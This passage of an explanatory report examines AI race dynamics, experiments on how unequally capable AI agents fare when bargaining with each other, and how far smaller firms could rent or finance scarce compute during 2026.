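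In that game, recklessness endangers only the reckless company. Firms have even less reason for restraint when the danger threatens everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence and shows that if a catastrophe would cost every firm the same, whoever caused it, that cost does not affect when each firm decides to move. Firms may then rush ahead even though they expect to lose money.

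Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much such a race might speed up AI development. In the model, three laboratories compete while AI advances from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. They finish in 18 months if they race, but would take 69 months if they all had to follow a common limit on the share of compute used for research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The limit would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

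Racing in the model leaves less time for safety research to build up. It does not cut safety budgets, because the laboratories spend 5% of their compute on safety throughout. A year of that research reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If every laboratory spent 25% of its compute on safety but the race continued, the risk would fall only to about 54%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and does not present them as estimates. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would devote half their compute to research, so that strength is not an independent finding. Under these assumptions, competition for the commercial prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing. The rest arises because each laboratory ignores the danger it creates for the others. If the risk at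 full speed were 25% instead, competition for the prize would account for about 44%.

If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so it achieves much less than a common rule would. Gan expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit and no penalties. Sharing findings could help more. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Real laboratories keep some findings private and publish others late.

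Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their rivals paused too, though Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who quote both men in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms in this position. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. If the firms find out too slowly, racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium.

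Better monitoring does not always help. When firms are only moderately sure that their rivals are rational, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* likewise finds that verification slows a race during development but can destabilise its final stage. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms risk disaster whenever their technology gets ahead of safety. Faster safety progress makes restraint more likely, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as technology can.

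*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that states might still stop racing out of self-interest. In its model, if there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A winner that raced avoids catastrophe 85% of the time. Suppose, to simplify, that a country racing alone is certain to win, that two equal countries otherwise have even odds, and that a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both pause, each expects 1 − W/2. Racing alone is worth 0.85, so a country would break a pause only if W were more than 0.3.

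The damage from the race therefore depends on what its participants believe about the prize. If they expect the loser to catch up soon, W is small and a pause can last. If they expect the winner to dominate the world, W is close to 1 and each has a strong reason to race. Even with a W of 0.2, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, since it gets 0.77 instead of 0.68. Each would get 0.90 if both paused.

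## Do better-resourced agents win when agents meet?

The four views imply different results when unequal agents compete. If early leads grow into dominance, the better agent should win, and its owner should be able to spend the winnings on an even better one. If scale entrenches the largest firms, better agents should gain a little on each of many deals. If leads erode, a cheap model should do nearly as well as an expensive one. If the competition itself is harmful, both sides should end up paying for better agents without gaining much from them.

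Most of the experiments concern bargaining. A deal's surplus is the total gain it creates for the two sides. If a batch of battery cells costs the supplier $80,000 to make and is worth $120,000 to Alder, the surplus is $40,000, and a price of $95,000 gives Alder $25,000 of it. A better agent might increase the surplus, for instance by finding an order size that suits both firms, or it might only get its principal a larger share of the same surplus.

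### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their possessions. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted and how to negotiate, and Anthropic gave everyone a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

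Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know what differed between the runs or which one was real.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
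| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, so the last two differences are not significant.

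The price differences are large for a market where the median item sold for $12 and the average one for $20. The same buyer paid $65 for the folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The average participant sold about three items and bought about three in each run, so a Haiku user who traded that much would have lost roughly $15 to worse prices. These estimates are imprecise, and the true advantage for sellers could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 cents to $5. Anthropic also warns that the prices come only from completed deals, so the figures may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding promising trades.

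People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on prices. Fairness ratings can average near 4 even if individual deals were unfair in opposite directions. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. The satisfaction figures are compatible with anything from a slight drop to a gain of about 0.7 points. So people may have noticed a difference that the experiment did not detect.

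The participants were also an unusual sample. They were volunteers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trading with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. Firms negotiating a supply contract would bargain harder, and a better agent might then be worth more. In this experiment, though, telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

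### Larger gains, less equally divided

Earlier laboratory experiments gave similar results. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of 100 real products, from electronics to houses, and had nine models haggle over 50 of them. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, the buyer's agent knew its own budget, and every model played both roles against every other. Stronger models generally got better prices. Among six Qwen models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones tended to do better in both roles.

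The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5, the weakest model, was buying, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers, compared with only 2.6 points across buyers when it was selling.

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator on price but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 made the most profit as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5. That ratio probably exaggerates the difference in skill. In a fifth of the trials, the buyer's budget was below the wholesale cost, so the seller's best choice was to make no deal, but GPT-3.5 tended to close deals whatever the budget.

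Larger budgets made buyers' agents worse at bargaining. Agents with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts, even though their instructions were to get the lowest price. A rich principal might therefore do better by understating the budget to its agent.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) measured separately how much the players gained in total and how they divided it. In more than 5,000 games, over 30 models divided items, negotiated treaties or chose public projects to fund together. The researchers ranked the models' capability using ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. More capable models increased the joint gains and also took more from weaker opponents. The change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the capability range of current frontier models.

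The weaker side can still benefit if the surplus grows enough. Suppose two firms with weak agents make a deal with a surplus of $90,000 and each gets $45,000. If one firm upgrades its agent and the surplus rises to $99,000, the other firm is better off only if it keeps more than about 45% of the new total. With a 40% share, it gets $39,600, which is less than it got when both agents were weak.

The results also varied with the game. According to the fuller abstract of the conference paper *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, greater capability did not always help when the players' interests conflicted strongly. A 2026 thesis with the same title found in preliminary tests that advantages could persist and sometimes grow with more than two players, partly because stronger agents gained from coalitions. The thesis found some of the clearest signs of exploitation in treaty bargaining, but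 the conference paper found that game more robust to unequal ability than the other two, so it is too early to say that a weak state's agent would be safer in diplomacy than in a market.

In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), Shah, Agarwal and colleagues concluded the opposite, that more capable models do not bargain better. They simulated the sale of a house for which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, GPT-4.1-mini at $225,000, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500. But each of the four small models tested negotiated only with a copy of itself. Whatever a model gave up as seller it gained as buyer, so we can't tell from the prices which model would win against another.

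### When the provider matters more than the capability

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Alder's problem. A buyer who knows whether demand will be high or low negotiates with a seller who does not. They have up to ten rounds to exchange offers, each specifying a quantity and a payment, and in most versions the deal loses value with each round of delay. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (one strong, one middling and one weak).

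More capable models created more value. The strong models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus before the cost of delay was deducted, and the weak ones 91.0%. The weak models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middling models and none for the strong ones. Much of the benefit of upgrading for a firm that uses the cheapest agents therefore comes from avoiding such mistakes.

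Within one company's range, the better model also took a larger share. Liang and Xu tested GPT-5.2 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini in all four combinations, with 240 negotiations each. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus:

| | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Each side gains by upgrading, whichever model the other uses. But if both upgrade, the buyer's share falls from 41.9% to 37.9%, and the buyer also pays for a more expensive model. Upgrading to GPT-5.2 gains the buyer 10.4 percentage points against a supplier that uses GPT-5-mini, and only 2.7 points against one that already uses GPT-5.2. The smaller of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the pattern looks like the arms race described in the fourth view, and OpenAI collects fees from both sides.

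When models from different companies negotiated, capability was a poor predictor of which would win. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model, achieved about as much of the surplus as GPT-5.2 when each played against itself. But when selling to the other companies' strongest models, it kept only 27.3%, compared with 43.3% for GPT-5.2 and 47.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus for itself, while Qwen3-Max tended to answer with a price equal to its costs plus a margin.

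*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) also found that models have distinct bargaining styles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller and badly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did much worse than GPT-4.1, although the two have similar scores on general tests. Opening offers strongly predicted final prices, with a correlation of 0.91 when Gemini 2.5 Pro played against itself.

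If part of a model's advantage comes from bolder opening offers, rivals could copy it for free, which would support the view that leads shrink over time. But in Project Deal, telling an agent to be aggressive did not get better prices.

How patient each agent was told to be, a setting that costs nothing, had the largest measured effect on how Liang and Xu's agents divided the surplus. Patient buyers got much more than impatient ones. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share, but all the factors in that analysis together explained only about 15% of the variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total. The instructions also told each agent the other side's true patience, but a real supplier would have little reason to believe Alder's agent when it claimed that it could wait.

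### Paying for longer reasoning

A firm with money can buy a better model, more reasoning by the same model, or more copies of it. Extra reasoning has so far done little to help agents bargain. When Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, more effort led to agreement in fewer rounds but did not significantly change the split. Zhang and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets did not reliably improve bargaining results.

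If these findings apply to Alder, it would get its supply contract sooner, but not at a lower price, if it gave up other tasks to let its agent reason for longer.

Some reasoning does seem necessary. Two of Liang and Xu's weak models do not reason before answering, and they made nearly all the loss-making deals. GPT-4o-mini made them in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weak model that does reason, made them in 2.9%. The two models that do not reason were also the oldest, which may explain part of the difference. Further effort adds little, possibly because once an agent can reliably calculate its own profit, the price depends mostly on what the other side will accept, which the agent cannot work out by calculation alone.

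### Paying for more copies

Copies of an agent are most useful when the work splits into separate jobs. Liang and Xu note that Walmart already uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Each negotiation needs little coordination with the rest, so each new copy adds about as much as the last until the firm runs out of suppliers. An advantage of a few dollars per deal adds up over many deals, as the second view predicts.

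Copies that work on a single job bring smaller returns. If a fraction p of the job can run in parallel, s agents finish it faster than one agent by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, if 90% of a job can be split among agents working at the same time, ten agents can finish it at most about five times as fast as one, and 10,000 agents less than ten times as fast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested this formula on teams of language models. The teams gained the most speed on jobs with many independent parts and almost none on jobs in which each step depended on the last. Even on the most divisible jobs, the speedup was well below the formula's limit.

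Copies can also pool their answers to one question, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n agents each estimate the lowest price a supplier will accept, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent estimates. If ρ is 0.5, 16 copies are worth 1.9 independent agents, and 10,000 copies are worth 2. If ρ is 0.1, the figures are 6.4 and 10.

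Experiments with small open-weight models show the same levelling-off. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), Yang, Qu and colleagues found that two agents with different set-ups could match or beat 16 identical ones. On one set of science questions, 16 agents with the same assigned persona answered 84.9% correctly by voting, while four with different personas answered 85.7%. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a small pilot test that estimates whether a team has such a ceiling before a firm pays for more agents.

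Too many copies of one model can make the result worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as researchers added copies, because the agents repeated one another and followed conflicting lines of reasoning. On logic and algebra questions, accuracy with one Llama model fell by about 27% between one agent and eight. The amount of text the agents produced and read grew with the square of their number, so doubling a team roughly quadrupled the text it had to process. The congestion experiments showed that agents competing for a shared resource can also crowd one another out.

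Better models may reduce the need for teams of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, and found that coordination improved performance less when a single agent was already doing well.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that several limited agents may outperform one better agent, especially if they use different models, instructions or tools. That would favour a small firm like Alder, which can afford four cheap models from four companies more easily than 1,000 copies of the best model.

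### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In research, unlike voting, one success is enough, provided someone can recognise it. If each independent attempt at a problem has a one in 1,000 chance of success, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of solving it, and 10,000 attempts are almost certain to. A firm that can afford 10,000 attempts then has an advantage that a rival limited to 100 would not easily overcome through better organisation.

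The most striking example so far is the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved that it can. They found the proof on 5 September 2026, 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models write) in the process. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

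OpenAI asked some groups of its 10,000 copies to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they do not, and it encouraged different approaches. It then collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. This fits the finding that varied agents are more useful than identical ones.

The larger number of agents and the better model both contributed, but the case does not show how much each mattered, because nobody ran the same attempt with fewer agents. OpenAI used a model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and replaced it with an improved version partway through. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. That took about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes.

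Credit for the result is in dispute. OpenAI began its work after hearing rumours about the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. The two had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. After a year of mostly slow progress, they had a computer-checked proof by 22 August for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Their version of the equations included an outside force on the fluid. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

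Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Bubeck denied this, saying that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means. Scientific American reports, however, that OpenAI's solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force.

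Even by OpenAI's own account, a rumour prompted its effort. On the third view, such news helps followers catch up with leaders, as it did when OpenAI announced o1. In this case the follower had enormous compute and reached the full solution within days. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of what happens when a company that supplies researchers with AI tools can also use vastly more resources to compete with them. Alder's cloud company and model provider could one day do the same with a promising motor design, so this episode is better evidence for entrenchment than for erosion.

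But compute did not decide the whole contest. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper arguing that a fluid can reach infinite speed even with no outside force acting on it. Many mathematicians regard the case without an outside force as the real problem (Faisal, 2026, *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*). Alpöge's employer is also one of the world's largest users of compute, so this was not a contest between a side with ample compute and a side with little.

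### When access matters more than budget

Some impressive results cost little for anyone who already has the right model. If the 880,000 hours of agents' work on Navier–Stokes cost $5 million, then at the same rate the 5,000 hours that solved the related problem without viscosity would have cost less than $30,000, excluding the cost of training the model.

Many firms could afford that but lacked the model, which Quanta Magazine notes was not available to the public. In such a contest, whoever controls access to the model has more influence than whoever owns the most chips, unless one company does both.

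### Whether small gains compound

None of these experiments shows whether the winners' advantage grows over time. Anthropic asks whether such advantages might compound existing inequalities, but Project Deal could not test this because it lasted a week and nobody could spend their winnings on a better agent.

Suppose Alder and Birch each have $1 million to trade with. Birch's agent earns 5% a month and Alder's better agent earns 7%. If both firms pay out their profits, Alder earns $20,000 more each month, and the gap stays the same size. If both reinvest, Alder has nearly twice as much capital as Birch after three years. If Alder can also use its profits to improve its agent, its growth rate rises and it pulls away faster, as the first view predicts. But if Alder's agent costs only $1,000 a month more than Birch's, Birch should buy the same one. The gap would then last only if Birch could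 not get the better agent or did not notice that its own was weaker.

Sharp and colleagues propose measuring performance in controlled contests between agents of different capability. To test whether early gains compound, such a contest would have to run for many rounds and let some traders reinvest their winnings. Researchers could set up several separate markets and randomly give half the traders in each a better agent at the start. In one market, traders would have to keep their winnings until the end. In a second, they could spend them on more goods to trade. In a third, they could also buy better models, extra copies or longer reasoning at market prices. If gains compound through better agents, the difference in prices between the two halves should widen only in the third market. If traders with weaker agents upgrade instead, the difference should shrink. Researchers could also tell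 some traders after each round what a better agent would have earned them, to test whether the gap persists because traders don't know what they are missing.

If the sellers' advantage grew by half, from $2.68 an item to $4.02, the experiment would need roughly 10,000 trades in each period compared to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is about 13 times as many trades as Project Deal's four markets produced together. It is feasible, since Liang and Xu mention a recent competition in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations.

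## Can a latecomer buy the compute it needs?

If Birch's agent is worse than Alder's because Birch has fewer chips, Birch can try to rent more. As long as anyone with money can do this, it matters little who holds the chips today. The year 2026 is a good test of whether they can, because compute was scarce for most of the year and became easier to find in late November.

### How much was left for others

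Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five best-supplied developers used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for perhaps 15% to 20% of the world total. Most of the rest was in use, probably for recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and open-weight models, so a newcomer had to outbid an existing user or wait for new chips.

The two leading developers were also expanding faster than the supply. In an illustration that Epoch AI itself calls naive, two firms start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have each year, while the total only triples. They grow a third faster than the total, so their share after t years is

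0.2 × (4/3)ᵗ

This comes to about 40% after 2.5 years and 80% after five. If the world's compute at the start is 100, the amounts are:

| Years | Two firms | Everyone else | Two firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 640 | 919 | 41% |
| 5 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% |

Everyone except the two firms would still have almost 50 times as much compute as at the start. That would be plenty for a bicycle maker that wants to answer its customers' emails. But the others would be in a weaker position in contests that depend on relative compute, such as training the best model, because their combined compute would have gone from four times the two firms' total to less than a fifth of it.

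The two firms could not keep this up, because they would have all the world's compute before the end of the sixth year. Epoch AI argues that once the firms had used up the slack, they could keep quadrupling only if the world's spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled every year. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled every year, it would be $8 trillion in 2030. The leaders will probably slow to the industry's pace at some point, and a latecomer's prospects depend on how much of the world's compute they have taken by then.

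### Rents rise and contracts lengthen

Rental prices for AI chips began to climb in late 2025. A one-year contract for an Nvidia H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October and $2.35 in March, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in *硅谷AI现状*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. By May, Epoch AI put the year's rise in chip rents at about 30%. Nvidia's finance chief said that even the A100, a chip from 2020, had become 15% more expensive to rent, as Duprey (2026) reports in *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand*. Old chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, so renters seem to have been taking whatever was available.

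AI companies also rationed their computing power. *Silicon ceiling* (2026), in The Economist, reports that Anthropic began limiting use of its tools at busy times in March, while OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, to free capacity for other work. Customers on flat monthly subscriptions were the most exposed to rationing. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that someone who uses a model ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much, but a subscriber pays the same fee. Customers who pay for each token cover the cost of their own use, so the provider has less reason to limit them.

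Firms that rented chips directly faced stricter contracts as well as higher prices. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). 华尔街见闻 reported that some cloud companies asked start-ups to pay up to 30% of a contract's value in advance or find a guarantor.

Suppose Alder wants to rent 1,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour each. One month costs about $1.7 million, roughly $500,000 more than at October's price. A three-year contract costs about $62 million, with 30% of that, $18.5 million, due upfront. Alder's agents might easily earn back $1.7 million a month, but the firm may be unable to raise $18.5 million before they have earned anything. Contract terms can therefore exclude a small firm that could afford the rent.

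Long contracts also force a renter to guess its needs years ahead. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, that small changes in growth rates compound into very different outcomes. A firm whose workload grows by 10% a month needs about 10 times as much compute after two years, while one growing by 12% a month needs about 15 times as much. A firm that plans for the higher rate but grows at the lower one leaves a third of its chips idle, and one that makes the opposite mistake has to turn customers away. A hyperscaler can use spare chips elsewhere in its business, but a start-up with a single product cannot.

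Some start-ups got around these terms through their investors. The start-up investor Y Combinator opened a cluster of chips for its own companies in July, so a start-up's access to chips could depend on who had invested in it.

### When the supplier is a competitor

In the spring Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1 from its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic's chief executive had also asked Meta for compute, but Meta declined. Spread over Colossus 1 alone, $15 billion a year would come to about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, more than twice the March price of an H100 on a one-year contract. The payment also covered part of Colossus 2, so the real rate was lower, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still have paid a large premium.

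Anthropic's growth is the best evidence that money can make up for a late start. It reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. By November 2026 its spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) that, under the current agreement, Anthropic is to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceX has delivered all the promised capacity. Three months of these payments would nearly equal Anthropic's entire spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Few latecomers could pay that much, and Anthropic could do so only because its revenue had grown so fast.

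A competitor whose models are behind may earn more by renting out its chips than by using them. SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, and Musk has sidelined some of the company's own AI projects. However, the agreement with Anthropic allows cancellation at 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceX would be reluctant to give up $3.1 billion a month, but if its own models improved enough to earn more than that, it could take the chips back faster than Anthropic could replace Colossus.

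In June the Financial Times reported that Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models. Google could not supply as much computing capacity as Meta wanted (Constantin, 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*). Other customers faced limits too, but Meta was among the hardest hit. Meta is one of the world's richest companies, so a lack of money can hardly explain the limits. Google was short of chips itself and had agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for more.

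Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved some of the work to its own model, Muse Spark. A firm like Alder, which has no model of its own, could turn to another provider or an open-weight model, but it would have to move its agents in a hurry and perhaps accept a worse model.

By autumn, teams inside Google, the company that owns the most compute, were short of it too. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, The Wall Street Journal, 9 October 2026) describes how Google lost the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back from his own start-up. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. Any chip that Google rents to an outsider is one that some group inside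 Google would like to use. An outsider's offer therefore has to be worth more to Google than its own research, and the value of that research is hard to estimate.

### Borrowing to build

A latecomer can also have new data centres built, but somebody usually has to borrow billions of dollars before the first chip runs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when it was earning less than $9 billion a year.

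Most of that debt, $34.5 billion, pays for Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if the payments stop. Broadcom, a supplier that profits when customers install more TPUs, has promised to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion, with similar support from Google, pays for five data centres that a company called Fluidstack will rent on Anthropic's behalf.

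The interest rates roughly show what such support is worth. Lenders charge 5.75% on $24 billion that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it does not. A latecomer that borrowed $10 billion at the higher rate would pay an extra $275 million a year. This difference overstates the value of Broadcom's backing, because the lenders without it are also repaid last. Still, they lent $4.5 billion to a project that depended on a young company's lease payments, which suggests that an established backer helps but is not always essential.

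Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth at the leading developers, and the amounts raised have kept growing. In August, Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs stack $71 billion in chip lease debt in 60 days* reported that Anthropic had used Broadcom's backing to reach $71 billion of private credit in two months. But Hoffman (2026) reports in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* that by October lenders were becoming noticeably more fearful.

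The two accounts are compatible if lenders have become choosier. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May, and few borrowers can show similar growth. Its backers also gain when it expands, since Google sells it chips while competing with it in models. A newcomer would have to persuade lenders without that record, and the suppliers best placed to guarantee its debts might prefer to support a customer they already have.

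Even a newcomer with the money would have to wait. Bryant (2026) reports in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* that shortages of equipment and labour and slow permits are holding up data-centre projects. According to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*, the largest buyers order Nvidia chips years ahead. In the short run, a firm with more money can outbid the others for chips, but if all of them have more money, they mostly push up prices.

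### Rents fall in November

In late November SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. It also said that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX was now offering to others for early 2027 at around $5 an hour. Musk disputed that demand was weakening. According to 凤凰网, he said Anthropic had told him it would very probably want much more compute, although Anthropic executives had told analysts earlier in the month that the agreement would not run beyond the middle of 2027.

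Other reports pointed to spare capacity. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Three days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that AI start-ups were quietly trying to sublet servers. According to a summary in Faisal's (2026) *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, one of them was a well-known company that earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. It still had to pay rent on the servers when it paused training.

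Subletting partly reverses the effect of long contracts. In the spring, those contracts tied up chips that newcomers wanted. By December, some firms that had rented too many chips were offering to sublet them, perhaps for only a few weeks at a time, though they still had to pay for their own contracts. A small firm that had waited could then rent chips without a three-year commitment.

EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk's claim that rents had fallen for groups of up to about 5,000 chips but had risen, in some cases significantly, for larger, tightly connected clusters, so SpaceX's average price was still going up. Musk is the seller and wants the market to look strong, but his claim fits the two kinds of demand. Alder needs a few hundred chips that can work separately on thousands of customer queries, while a firm training a frontier model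 needs many thousands that exchange data constantly. If Musk is right, the fall in rents helped firms like Alder but did little for anyone hoping to challenge OpenAI.

The fall was also small next to the rise before it. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, cites an index of actual rental deals compiled by the company Ornn. In late November the H200 rented for $6.53 an hour, 16% below its peak earlier that month. Rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, were down about 9% from their peak but still 48% higher than in late August. In May the same index had recorded a much steeper fall for the H200, from $7 to about $4 in three weeks, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*. That fall did not mark the end of the shortage, and the H200's rent rose again within months.

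### Whether scarcity will last

Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much work the world's chips can do and how much people want from them. For *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), its researchers took all the Blackwell chips in two of Nvidia's main product lines sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute. They calculated how fast these chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, and adjusted the result to match 111 test runs of a closely related model. The answer depends heavily on how much the model has to read before it writes 1,000 tokens:

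| Tokens the model reads | Tokens all these chips could write per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could supply at least five times that for short requests, but might supply only an eighth of it for the longest ones. Agents tend to make long requests because they keep documents, code and earlier steps in memory. A shortage could therefore affect a firm's agents severely while people asking short questions hardly noticed it.

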